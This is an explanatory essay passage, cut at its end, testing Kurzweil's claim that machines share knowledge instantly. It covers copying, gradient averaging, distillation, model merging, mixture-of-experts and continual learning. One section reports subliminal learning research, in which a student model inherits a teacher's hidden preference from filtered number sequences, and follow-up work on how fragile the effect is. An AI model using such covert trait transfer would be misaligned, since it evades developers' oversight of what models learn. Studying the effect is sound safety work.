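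Working memory may give machines a clearer advantage. People can hold about five long words in immediate memory, while some current models accept around a million tokens in their context. Genewein and colleagues expect working memory to keep growing as hardware improves, but they also list handling very long contexts as one of the practical weaknesses of today's models. A model that can fit a thousand pages into its context may still miss a contradiction between page 12 and page 900.

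### Half a million workers

Sotala contrasts copying a digital mind with raising a child, which he says cost American parents between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A person usually needs two or three decades to become capable of productive work. A digital mind can start work as soon as someone loads it onto a computer, and the only cost is the hardware.

How many copies could a developer run? A rough answer comes from the hardware that trained the model. Training costs about 6ND operations, where D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer spends about 2N operations on producing an output and another 4N on working out the slopes that determine how to change the weights. Generating a token afterwards takes only the 2N. In the time that training took, the same hardware could therefore generate

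6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

N cancels out. A larger model needs more hardware to train in a given time, and that hardware can then run the larger model.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens. With that value of D and a 90-day training run, the hardware could generate 45 trillion tokens in the same length of time, or about 5.8 million a second. If each worker generates 10 tokens a second, the developer could run about 580,000 of them at once. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 2.4 million people working 40 hours a week.

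The calculation makes several simplifications. It assumes that the hardware generates tokens as efficiently as it trains, but generation is usually less efficient because the hardware spends more time waiting for memory. It leaves out the tokens each copy reads and the extra computation a long context requires. It also assumes the developer uses all the hardware to run copies, leaving none for experiments or training the next model. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different numbers.

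| Change to the example | Copies |
|---|---|
| No change | 580,000 |
| Generation is a fifth as efficient as training | 116,000 |
| Each copy reads nine tokens for every one it writes | 58,000 |
| Each copy generates 100 tokens a second | 58,000 |
| Training took 45 days on twice the hardware | 1,160,000 |

If the first three changes all applied, only about 1,200 copies could run, though each would generate ten times as many tokens a second as in the original example. Another error makes the estimate too low. The 6ND rule covers one pass through the training text, but Genewein and colleagues say that later training stages have started to match or exceed this first stage in the amount of computing they use. A developer who uses as much computing for the later stages as for the first, over the same 90 days, needs twice the hardware and could run twice as many copies.

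The number of machine copies that could run would also grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate this growth from three trends: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold. After ten years at that rate, 10 billion copies could run for every one that can run today, more than the number of people alive. They estimate that even if investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed workload would fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade.

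The exponential trend may not continue for a decade, and according to the report, more capable models may need much more computing power per copy. But the estimate for present hardware doesn't depend on this growth, so copying is already a large advantage, at least in the number of workers. It is a separate question whether half a million identical workers would achieve much more than a few hundred.

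### Twenty seconds or 6,500 years

Ray Kurzweil thought that sharing knowledge was perhaps the most important advantage of machines. In an interview on Tom Peters's website, he said computers could share knowledge a million times faster than human language allows.

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that human languages convey about 39 bits of information a second on average, despite large differences in how they sound. The 17 languages studied carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French research organisation CNRS. A syllable carries 5 bits if predicting it is as hard as choosing among 32 equally likely syllables, and 8 bits if there are 256. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to say more syllables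 a second, so the information rate stays about the same. For example, six syllables a second at 6.5 bits each give 39 bits a second.

Suppose a machine has a trillion weights and stores each in 8 bits, for a total of 8 trillion bits. A fast network link that carries 400 billion bits a second can copy them in 20 seconds. A person reading them aloud nonstop at 39 bits a second would need about 6,500 years. The link is about ten billion times as fast as speech, so Kurzweil's figure of a million was far too low by today's standards.

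However, the file contains much less knowledge than its size suggests. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, it holds at most 3.6 trillion bits of memorised information, which would take about 2,900 years to convey by speech. At 2 bits per weight it would take about 1,600 years, and at 0.8 bits about 650. The link still takes 20 seconds, because it has to carry the whole file. The correction reduces the original ten-billion-fold advantage by a factor of between two and ten, which still leaves an advantage of at least a billion.

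A more serious objection is that people never try to transmit everything they know. A doctor explaining a diagnosis to another doctor may need only a few sentences, because they share years of training. The figure of 39 bits per second measures how hard the syllables are to predict, not how much the listener learns from them. A fair comparison would measure how long it takes to pass on one new skill. The weight file is less impressive by that measure, because copying it replaces everything the receiving machine knew.

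In most present systems, running copies communicate in text, so the advantage is closer to the reading ratio above. A person needs about 40 minutes to read a report of 10,000 words, while a model that reads 30,000 words a second needs a third of a second. That is still very useful, but the report has to be written first, which takes more than two minutes at 75 words a second.

### Would progress stop at the human level?

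Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence. The first three are faster input and output, faster internal processing, and larger working memory with better memorisation. Machines can also make lossless copies of themselves, including everything they have learned, and share their experiences at high bandwidth. The sixth, which Kurzweil's examples hardly touch on, is that an AI can move to a different computer, perhaps even while running, and so benefit from faster or more efficient hardware. All six advantages grow as computing power increases. People benefit from better computers too, but Genewein and colleagues argue that AI benefits more.

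This is one reason the authors think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level. Another is that progress could continue even if no single system became more intelligent. They imagine millions or billions of human-level copies, each running orders of magnitude faster, and find it hard to deny that this would be a step change.

Another argument that machines could surpass humans uses the theory of an ideal agent called AIXI, which earns the highest possible average score over all tasks that a computer could in principle describe, with simpler tasks counting for more. The human level is one point on this scale, with plenty of room above it. But no computer can run AIXI, so the theory shows that higher scores are possible without showing that anyone will build a system that reaches them.

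The paper therefore predicts that progress will stop where computing power becomes too expensive or yields too little improvement, and it finds no reason why that should happen at the level of an average person. But it says only that a plateau there is unlikely "at least" for collectives of AI systems. This claim depends heavily on copies working well together.

The report's standard for superintelligence requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A machine that equalled human experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them, would fall between this standard and the report's version of human-level AI, which matches the median person. According to the report, it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. Such a machine is close to the one Kurzweil describes, before any gains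 from speed or numbers.

Digital machines also have disadvantages. Analogue computing, which works with continuous signals as brains partly do, could in principle use less energy. People may also benefit from being able to take in and express so little information. The report cites an argument by N. Lawrence that this limit forces them to form deep, simplified models of the world, which a machine with huge bandwidth might never need to do. More computing power won't remove every limit, because experiments take time, measurements are imprecise, and some problems are too complex for any computer to solve exactly.

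The caveat most relevant to Kurzweil is what the paper calls the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mostly from human writing, so they inherit concepts such as force and causality that people took centuries to develop. They may be unable to invent comparable concepts, in which case they might surpass humans only in speed and memory. The paper describes a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. According to the paper, it is highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

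They are probably right, but no single person with the science of 1650 could have done it either. It took many people more than two centuries, with experiments along the way. A fairer test would give a large group of such models the same chance to experiment and build on one another's work.

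## How can one machine pass its learning to another?

Adding a skill to a neural network that already has others is harder than installing speech recognition software, which Kurzweil's customers did in seconds. Engineers can copy a network's weights, average the changes that several copies make as they learn, or train one network to imitate another. They can also add the weight changes of separately trained networks, join separately trained parts, or feed one network's internal signals into another. Which of these works depends mostly on how closely the two machines are related.

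### Copies that learn together

Copying a network's weights transfers its learning exactly and without training, but the receiving network must have the same design. Copying also replaces whatever the receiving network had learned. If a network that plays chess receives the weights of one that speaks French, it will be able to speak French but no longer play chess.

Averaging lets copies learn different things without overwriting one another. All the copies start with the same weights, W. Each one studies its own data and works out a slope for every weight. The computers then average the slopes, and every copy applies the same change:

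new W = W − η × (g1 + g2 + … + gK) / K

Here η is the learning rate, K is the number of copies and g1 to gK are their lists of slopes.

Two copies of the one-weight network from the first section start with a weight of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. Copy A gets an input of 2 whose right answer is 3, and computes a slope of −8. Copy B gets an input of 1 whose right answer is 2, and computes a slope of −3. The mean slope is −5.5, so both copies change their weight to 1.05. Copy A's loss on copy B's example falls from 2.25 to about 0.9, although copy A never trained on it. A single copy trained on both examples at once would have made the same change, because the slope of an average loss is the average of the slopes.

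Developers use this method whenever they train a large model on many processors. For *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens in three days, using 512 processors and batches of 4 million tokens. The model was updated 250,000 times, or about once a second. If the processors divided each batch equally, each handled about 7,800 tokens per update, and the update combined what was learned from all 4 million.

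The copies have to communicate constantly, though. In the previous section's example, a network link needed 20 seconds to send a trillion weights. There are as many slopes as weights, so 250,000 exchanges over that link would take 58 days. Developers mostly avoid this delay by putting the processors close together with much faster connections. In federated learning, computers in different places also share updates, but keep their data private. Shi and colleagues say this method has seen little use for language models, because synchronising the computers takes a lot of resources and the resulting models perform worse.

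The copies would need to communicate less if they trained alone and averaged their weights at the end, but the result would differ. Copy A would reach a weight of 1.5 and copy B a weight of 2, which average to 1.75, while the weight with the lowest total loss on the two examples is 1.6. The error is small here, but it can be much larger in a network with billions of weights if the copies train separately for long enough that their weights become very different.

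### Hinton's immortal machines

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped introduce the standard algorithm for training neural networks, thinks averaging gives digital machines a huge advantage over brains. In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) contrasts digital and analogue computers. A digital computer keeps software separate from hardware, so the same model can run on many machines and outlive any of them. This separation requires precisely made chips and a lot of energy. An analogue computer could use very little power by learning to exploit the peculiarities of its own circuits, as Hinton thinks biology does. But its knowledge would be useless in circuits with different peculiarities, so it would be lost when the hardware failed.

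Hinton has called this "mortal computation" since 2022. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) proposes a learning method that might suit such hardware and describes the same trade-off. Mortal computers could save a great deal of energy, but there would be no natural way to copy their programs to millions of other devices.

An old analogue computer could still teach a new one by giving it outputs to mimic. Hinton compares this to education, which he calls "a slow and painful process". By contrast, thousands of identical digital agents can each train on a different dataset and then average their weight changes. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he said in a 2025 lecture that this makes them millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

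Hinton's contrast explains why nobody can copy a knowledge of French from one brain to another. Even a complete list of one person's connection strengths would not fit another person's neurons. But he is comparing copies of one machine with different people. Two language models with different designs are much like two brains in this respect, since their weights don't correspond and may differ in number. Averaging those weights would be meaningless, so one model would have to learn from the other's outputs, as people do. Even between copies, averaging mainly speeds up learning. One copy could learn from all the same data if it had thousands of times as long.

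*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an opinion piece on the Korean news site OhmyNews, accuses Hinton of giving the public a misleading picture. It argues that copies don't do "exactly the same thing", as Hinton puts it, because chips and their software can round numbers slightly differently. This is true, but a copy that rounds differently can still use what another copy has learned, such as French. The article also asks what happens if one copy's data raises a weight while another's lowers it. This happens all the time in ordinary training, and the average is what one copy would have learned from both sets of data. The article's stronger objection is that today's language models don't change their weights while people use them, so copies in use have no weight changes to average.

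### Learning by imitation

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, is the digital version of Hinton's slow education. A developer gives the teacher model many prompts and records its answers. The student model then trains on those answers, which adjusts its weights so that its own answers become more like the teacher's.

If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities as well as its chosen words, the student can learn more from each answer. Suppose that the next word in a French sentence could be *chien*, *chat* or *loup*, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The student's loss is

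−(sum over words of teacher's probability × log2 of student's probability)

A student that gives the same words probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a loss of about 1.45 bits. The loss reaches its minimum of 1.16 bits when the student matches the teacher exactly. Seeing only the word *chien* would not have taught the student which of the other words was more plausible.

In distillation, the student network can have a different design from the teacher and far fewer weights, although training on probabilities is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens. But the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs for prompts the developer chose. If none of the prompts concerns Finnish tax law, the student will probably learn little about it, however well the teacher can answer questions on the subject. A small student may also lack the capacity to reproduce all the outputs it is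 trained on.

Training a student on text written by a teacher takes a moderate amount of computation by the standards of AI training. Suppose a teacher with a trillion weights writes a trillion tokens for a student with 100 billion weights. At the rates in the previous section, the teacher needs 2 × 10^24 operations to write them and the student needs 6 × 10^23 to learn from them. The total is about 3 percent of the computation needed to train the teacher on 15 trillion tokens. This method takes far more computation than copying a file, but it doesn't require access to the teacher's weights.

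A student model trained on a teacher model's output sometimes learns something that nobody meant to teach. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a teacher to love cats, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that wasn't made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction about cats, but it sometimes became much more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

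A small example shows how a student model could pick up a hidden trait from its teacher. Suppose a model has two weights, p and q. Its output on number prompts is p + q, and its liking for cats is q. The student starts with both weights at 0, and the teacher is the same model with q raised to 1, so its output on number prompts is 1. Training the student to produce 1 as well raises p and q equally until each is 0.5, which gives it half the teacher's liking for cats. In an unrelated student whose liking for cats is p − q, the same training would raise both weights to 0.5 and leave that liking at 0. If real models work this way, hidden traits should pass much more easily between models that began with the same weights.

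The example is only a rough guide, because the teacher's taste in the experiments came from an instruction, not from changed weights. The effect also seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it with 10,000 number sequences per dataset, then asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. They trained most students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. A number called the rank determines how large and flexible that addition is.

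Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. That share rose to 20.8 percent with an addition of rank 8 and 50.4 percent with rank 32, then fell to 10.3 percent with rank 512. When the team trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also largely depended on the student seeing the same opening instructions in the test as in training. When the researchers removed those instructions, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9 percent of answers.

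So subliminal learning would be a poor way to pass on a useful skill. It matters more as a warning that a student model may inherit its teacher's faults from data that looks harmless.

### Adding French to chess

Model merging tries to combine skills by arithmetic, without training the combined model. Two developers start with the same model, whose weights are W0. One trains it in French and gets W1, while the other trains it in chess and gets W2. The merged weights are

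W = W0 + a1(W1 − W0) + a2(W2 − W0)

The differences in brackets are called task vectors, and a1 and a2 set how much of each to add. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general form, with a separate coefficient for each skill.

A network with only two weights shows what can go wrong. Suppose W0 is (1, 1), French training changes it to (3, 2), and chess training changes it to (1, 0). The French difference is (+2, +1) and the chess difference is (0, −1). Adding both in full to W0 gives (3, 1). The first weight is right for French, and chess doesn't use it. But the changes to the second weight cancel, leaving it at 1.

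The loss for each skill is the squared distance between the network's weights and the values that skill needs. Merging reduces the French loss from 5 to 1 but leaves the chess loss at 1. Setting a2 to 2 changes the merged weights to (3, 0), which reduces the chess loss to 0 but raises the French loss to 4. For any value y of the second weight, the two losses add up to at least (y − 2)² + y², which is never less than 2. A larger network might avoid this conflict by using a third weight for chess.

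In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on image recognition. They trained a separate copy of a model on each of eight tasks, including recognising cars, traffic signs and satellite photographs, then added the differences. Models that combined two tasks kept, on average, 98.9 percent of the accuracy of the copies trained on a single task, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2 percent. The method needs no further training, but it does need some data for the tasks, because the researchers used a separate set of examples to choose how much of the differences to add.

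They could also remove a skill by subtracting its difference. In their largest model, this reduced average accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.8 percent to 19.0 percent, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 75.5 percent to 72.9 percent.

The method worked partly because the differences barely overlapped. Ilharco and colleagues found that most were nearly at right angles to one another, and that the largest exceptions were between similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the crucial condition weight disentanglement, which means roughly that each difference must affect the network's behaviour on its own task but not on the others. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) gives a related explanation. When merging works, the internal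 signals of the merged network are roughly the sum of the signals in the separate ones.

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav, Vu and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments on Google's PaLM-2 language models, which had between 1 and 64 billion weights. They trained specialist models for eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions, and merged two to eight of them at a time. A score of 1 meant the merged model did as well as the specialists did on their own tasks.

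| Starting model (8 billion weights) | Two specialists merged | Eight specialists merged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PaLM-2 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| PaLM-2 already trained to follow instructions | 0.91 | 0.86 |

How well specialists merge depends heavily on the model they started from. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on many instructions separates the weights that different tasks use. Larger models also merged better in nearly every comparison. On kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained for, merging more than six large, instruction-trained specialists produced a model that outperformed a single model trained on all eight tasks together.

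TIES-Merging, one of the methods tested, is designed to reduce conflicts between changes. It discards the small changes, checks whether the remaining changes to each weight add up to a rise or a fall, and averages only those in that direction. If learning French raised a weight by 1 and learning chess lowered it by 0.5, the method would keep the French change and drop the other. The changes no longer partly cancel, but the merged model still lacks the change needed for chess. With the largest instruction-trained models, plain averaging worked about as well.

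*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) extended these tests by merging up to nine specialists in models of different sizes. Most of the gain came from the first few specialists. Larger models needed fewer specialists to get close to the lowest loss they could reach, which suggests that they are easier to merge. With all nine merged, the average loss was 0.739 for a model with half a billion weights and 0.430 for one with 32 billion, but a larger model would have a lower loss anyway. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes research on merging at scale as showing both promise and limitations.

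All these experiments merged models derived from the same original. Yadav and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers could merge two networks without losing accuracy if the networks had shared part of their training, but accuracy could fall catastrophically if they had been trained separately throughout.

Averaging two networks can fail even when they have learned the same thing. Suppose that in one network, unit A detects cats and unit B detects dogs, and in the other they have swapped roles. If we write each unit's cat and dog weights as a pair, units A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the second. Averaging makes both units (0.5, 0.5), so the merged network can't tell a cat from a dog. Researchers have developed ways to match up the units before merging, but these are much more complicated than subtracting W0.

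### Experts joined by a router

Shi and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model was the first stage of FlexOlmo, which keeps different skills in different weights. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts. A small component called a router chooses which experts process each token.

Normally developers train the experts and the router together. Shi and colleagues wanted organisations to contribute without revealing their data, so they trained them apart:

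1. They trained a public model on general web text.
2. For each private dataset, they placed a second expert beside the public one. Both started with the same weights.
3. They froze the public expert and the layers the experts shared, then trained only the new expert and its part of the router on 50 billion tokens of the private data.
4. They put all the experts into one model and combined their parts of the router.

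The frozen public model keeps the experts compatible. Experts that have each been trained alongside it can work together, even though they were never trained with each other. In a smaller test with four datasets, the standard version averaged 46.7 points, compared with 38.8 for a version without this precaution.

The full model has the public expert and seven others for mathematics, code, news, creative writing, academic papers, educational text and Reddit posts. The team compared it with specialists, which were ordinary copies of the public model, each trained further on one dataset.

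| | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics | Code | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 42.4 |
| Mathematics specialist | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 41.8 |
| Code specialist | 29.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 52.4 |

The code specialist became much worse at general knowledge, but FlexOlmo gained most of the specialists' skill without that loss. It did better on general knowledge than the public model and every specialist, so the experts' skills may have complemented one another. The average in the table rises by 24 percent, well below the 41 percent average gain in the paper's abstract.

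FlexOlmo comes fairly close to Kurzweil's idea of downloading a skill. An owner of the public model could install a mathematics expert that somebody else had trained, and remove it later. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. Adding experts enlarged the model from 7 billion weights to 37 billion, of which it used 20 billion for each token. A mathematics expert built for this public model would be no use to a model that didn't contain the public model.

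### Sharing thoughts without words

A model can also receive another model's internal signals while it works. Between layers, a network represents each token, or word fragment, as a list of numbers called activations. FlexOlmo's public model has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. At 16 bits each, they take up about 65,000 bits, whereas choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. Most of the 65,000 bits may be redundant, but activations could still carry far more information than text.

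In their study of subliminal learning, Nief and colleagues used two versions of a model, a donor that had learned to favour a particular animal and a recipient that had not. While the recipient was answering, the researchers replaced some of its activations in the first half of the layers with the donor's. This was enough to recreate the donor's preference. It worked at many positions in the text, but not at the last token before the answer.

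The recipient didn't learn anything lasting, because its weights never changed. The transfer was also relatively easy because the two versions differed only in a small LoRA addition, so the activations had nearly the same meaning in both. For unrelated models, someone would have to train a system to translate one model's activations into the other's. Even then, the recipient would receive only what the donor was computing about the text it was processing, not everything it had learned.

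In *Coalescing Minds*, Kaj Sotala and the computer scientist Harri Valpola (2012) take the idea much further. They imagine connecting two brains as closely as the halves of one brain, until anything one mind can consciously recall is available to the other. They call the result a coalesced mind. The brains could also be connected more loosely and exchange information only occasionally. Copying memories is a special case in which one mind receives another's knowledge but keeps its own way of thinking.

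Their best argument for joining minds concerns an economist and a physicist. The two fields may be connected in a way that only someone who knew both deeply would notice. The economist and the physicist could find the connection by explaining their work to each other at length, but they would first have to know which parts to explain. Faster conversation doesn't solve this problem. A joined mind could draw on its knowledge of both fields whenever it thought about either.

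Joining brains is a very long way off. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and Sotala and Valpola think joining two minds would take at least millions of connections. The implant they cite, which let a person control a robotic hand by thought, had 96 electrodes. They admit that they skip many practical details and assume, among other things, that most of the cortex processes information in roughly the same way. For minds that keep separate streams of attention but share one memory, they propose combining the changes each stream makes to the connections. This is much like averaging updates, and it would be easiest for minds that started with the same connections.

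### How far can a machine download French?

Between identical machines, downloading French is almost as simple as Kurzweil says. It needn't even involve the whole weight file. LoRA replaces each large table of weights, W0, with

W = W0 + (α/r) × BA

where B and A are much smaller tables, r is the rank and α is a number that sets the strength of the change. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an addition of rank 8 contains 65,536 numbers, while the table has 16.8 million. A developer could train such an addition on French once and send it to every copy of the original model, which could load or remove it at will. A skill that needed larger changes might not fit into such a small file.

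Whether the receiver already has other training makes a big difference.

| Receiver | How it gets French | What happens to its other skills |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the original model | It loads the French model's weights or a French addition | They become the same as the French model's |
| A descendant of the original model that has learned chess | The developer merges in the French difference or adds a French expert | Chess may suffer, especially in a small model |
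| An unrelated model | It trains on the French model's answers | They may suffer during training |

Kurzweil's claim that machines can share a new skill with billions of others is therefore right for copies of one model and roughly right for closely related models. It is wrong for unrelated models, which have to learn the skill themselves, even if they can learn it much faster than people.

The simplest way to cover every skill may be to train them all into one model and copy it. In the smaller FlexOlmo test, a similar model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 points, compared with 47.8 for experts trained separately and then joined. However, the single model used about twice as much computing, and with equal computing it averaged only 46.3. Joining skills after separate training is therefore already competitive on a small scale, provided the developers planned for it from the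 start.

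## Can copies pool what they learn on the job?

Kurzweil claims that machines can share a new insight as soon as one of them has it. But copies of a finished model share only what it learned in training. For his claim to hold while machines are working, each copy has to learn from its own job, and someone has to combine what thousands of copies learn. Today's language models are bad at acquiring lasting new knowledge or skill after their main training ends, which researchers call continual learning.

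### What a copy loses when its task ends

Cost and safety are the main reasons developers keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. If the model changed with each user, the company would need a separate set of weights for each of them and extra computation to work out the changes. It would also have to test the model again after every change to check that it was still safe.

A deployed copy can therefore learn only within its context, which includes any corrections from the user. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes writing essays with a model. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result, its next suggestions are good. The model loses this understanding of his style when the session ends.

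*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new long-term ones. The model can use what it learned in training and what is in its current context, but it keeps nothing new once that context is gone. An employee with this condition would start each day without anything she had learned on the job.

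The software around a model can save a summary of one session and load it in the next, but summaries leave things out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compresses long sessions this way. Patel says it often then reverses an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard on, because the summary omitted the reason for it.

### Ten thousand first days

Suppose 10,000 copies each work for one day and pool everything they learn. In the ideal case, every copy then has 10,000 working days of experience, which is 40 years at 250 days a year. Patel doesn't give this figure, but he expects copies to pool their learning in a similar way if developers solve continual learning. Copies doing different jobs could combine their lessons, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence, even without further improvements to its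 algorithms.

Ten thousand first days on the job are not the same as a 40-year career, though, because no copy has seen how a contract it drafted worked out a year later. Patel's own test is whether an AI video editor can, after six months, understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Many copies can't learn this in an afternoon, because the audience has to watch the videos first.

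The gain also shrinks when copies meet the same situations. If a job contains 1,000 equally common situations and each copy meets one of them at random, the first 2,000 copies will meet about 865 between them. The other 8,000 can add only about 135. Repetition still has some value, because many observations are more reliable than one, but only if the copies make different mistakes. If the errors in any two copies' observations have a correlation of r, then n observations are worth

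n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 observations are worth about 99. Since identical copies share their weaknesses, some correlation is very likely.

Some lessons that copies learn on the job contradict each other. If one law firm wants a contract review to list every risk and another wants only the three most important, the copies working for them will learn opposite lessons. Both lessons are correct, but averaging them would produce a review that neither firm wants. The copies have to record which client each lesson applies to, and a lesson that applies to one client is useless for the others.

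Patel thinks people underestimate how much of this local knowledge most jobs require. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that it isn't worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task, when a human worker just picks these things up.

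It can also be hard to tell which lesson caused a success. Suppose copies succeed at 80 percent of their tasks. A copy that tries a useless trick will still succeed four times out of five, and may record the trick as the reason. Reliably distinguishing it from a trick that raises the success rate to 85 percent would take about 900 tasks with the trick and 900 without. At five tasks a day, one person would need well over a year, while ten thousand copies could finish in a morning. Pooling gives machines a big advantage here, but only if someone organises an experiment and chooses at random which copies use the trick, rather than just collecting their memories.

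### How a network forgets

Even a single copy can have trouble keeping what it learns. In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new, and this can happen even when the network has enough capacity for both.

Take a network with two weights, a and b, which outputs a times its first input plus b times its second. Both weights start at 0. In the first job, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2, so training raises both weights equally until each is 1. In the second job, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Training now raises a to 3 but leaves b at 1, because b has no effect on this job. If the network then goes back to the first job, it outputs 4, which is as far from the right answer as the 0 it output before any training.

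Weights of 3 and −1 would do both jobs perfectly. Training would have found them if it had alternated between the jobs, but nothing in the second job's examples pushed b down. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, but they then have to keep the old examples and pay to train on them again. That is a lot of trouble for a lesson as small as one client's dislike of semicolons.

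### Writing the lessons down

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to leave the weights unchanged and keep the lessons in files. Several recent systems do this with skill libraries. *SkillsVote* (2026) defines a skill as written instructions, scripts, the other software they need and a statement of when the skill applies.

*SkillClaw* (2026) describes one way to share such a library among agents that different people use. Each agent records and uploads its sessions, including the user's request, its own actions and any errors. A central program periodically goes through the sessions, updates the skills and sends them to all the agents, so neither the users nor the agents have to talk to one another. When an agent starts a task, it sees a catalogue of skills and loads the ones it needs.

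*SkillsVote* focuses more on preventing false lessons. It divides each session into smaller tasks, works out which skill the agent used in each and whether that skill caused the outcome, and saves only successful discoveries that other agents could reuse. This is sensible, though a program that evaluates one session at a time can still credit a skill for a success that was due to luck.

Files have an advantage over weights that matters for Kurzweil's claim, because models with different designs can read the same instructions but can't exchange weight changes. People can also read a skill, correct it or restore an earlier version. According to *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), systems already in use share skills between teams, and an improvement to a shared skill reaches every agent and product that depends on it.

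The weakness of sharing what is learned through written summaries is that people can't put everything they know into words. Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No set of notes would be good enough. He accepts that summaries work better in software engineering, where most of the work is already text.

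### Putting the lessons into the weights

The other possibility is to collect the copies' experience and retrain the model on it from time to time. In the December essay, Patel relays Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which learns from all of them in batches by distillation.

Companies already sell a more modest version, in which a model learns from one company's work rather than from every job in the world. The Russian edition of *Inc.* reports that the start-up Trajectory lets clients connect an open model to their software, collect data on how well it performs and automatically retrain it. The legal AI company Harvey uses the platform to teach models the details of contract analysis.

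Training on raw records may teach a model surprisingly little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on short passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. Training on a passage alone raised its accuracy from 32.7 percent to only 33.5 percent. Their method, SEAL, makes the model write better study notes:

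1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. A program trains a small LoRA addition to the weights on the list.
3. The changed model answers questions about the passage from memory.
4. The program uses the lists that helped most as examples to train the model to write better ones.

The team also tested the model on learning 200 passages together, which is a small version of pooling what 200 copies have read.

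| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and the model's own notes, without SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and notes by the larger model GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL gained 14.3 points on single passages and 11.1 points on 200 passages together, with five sets of notes for each of the 200. Pooling therefore kept about 78 percent of the gain. Zweiger and colleagues think the changes for different passages probably interfered with one another.

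When the model learned the passages in sequence, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined, although it never collapsed. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures how much each proposed change would make the model forget, then accepts it, scales it down or rejects it. Rejecting a change protects old knowledge but also keeps the model from learning the new material.

SEAL also needs questions with known answers to find out which notes work, and a copy that has just written a marketing plan has no such questions. Testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds because the program had to train and test a changed model. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five attempts at each passage, would take about four to six hours if the tests ran one after another.

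Add-on weights could at least keep contradictory lessons apart. A developer could train one set for each law firm and load it whenever a copy works for that firm. But lessons in separate add-ons aren't pooled, and merging the add-ons brings back the conflicts.

### Models that keep changing

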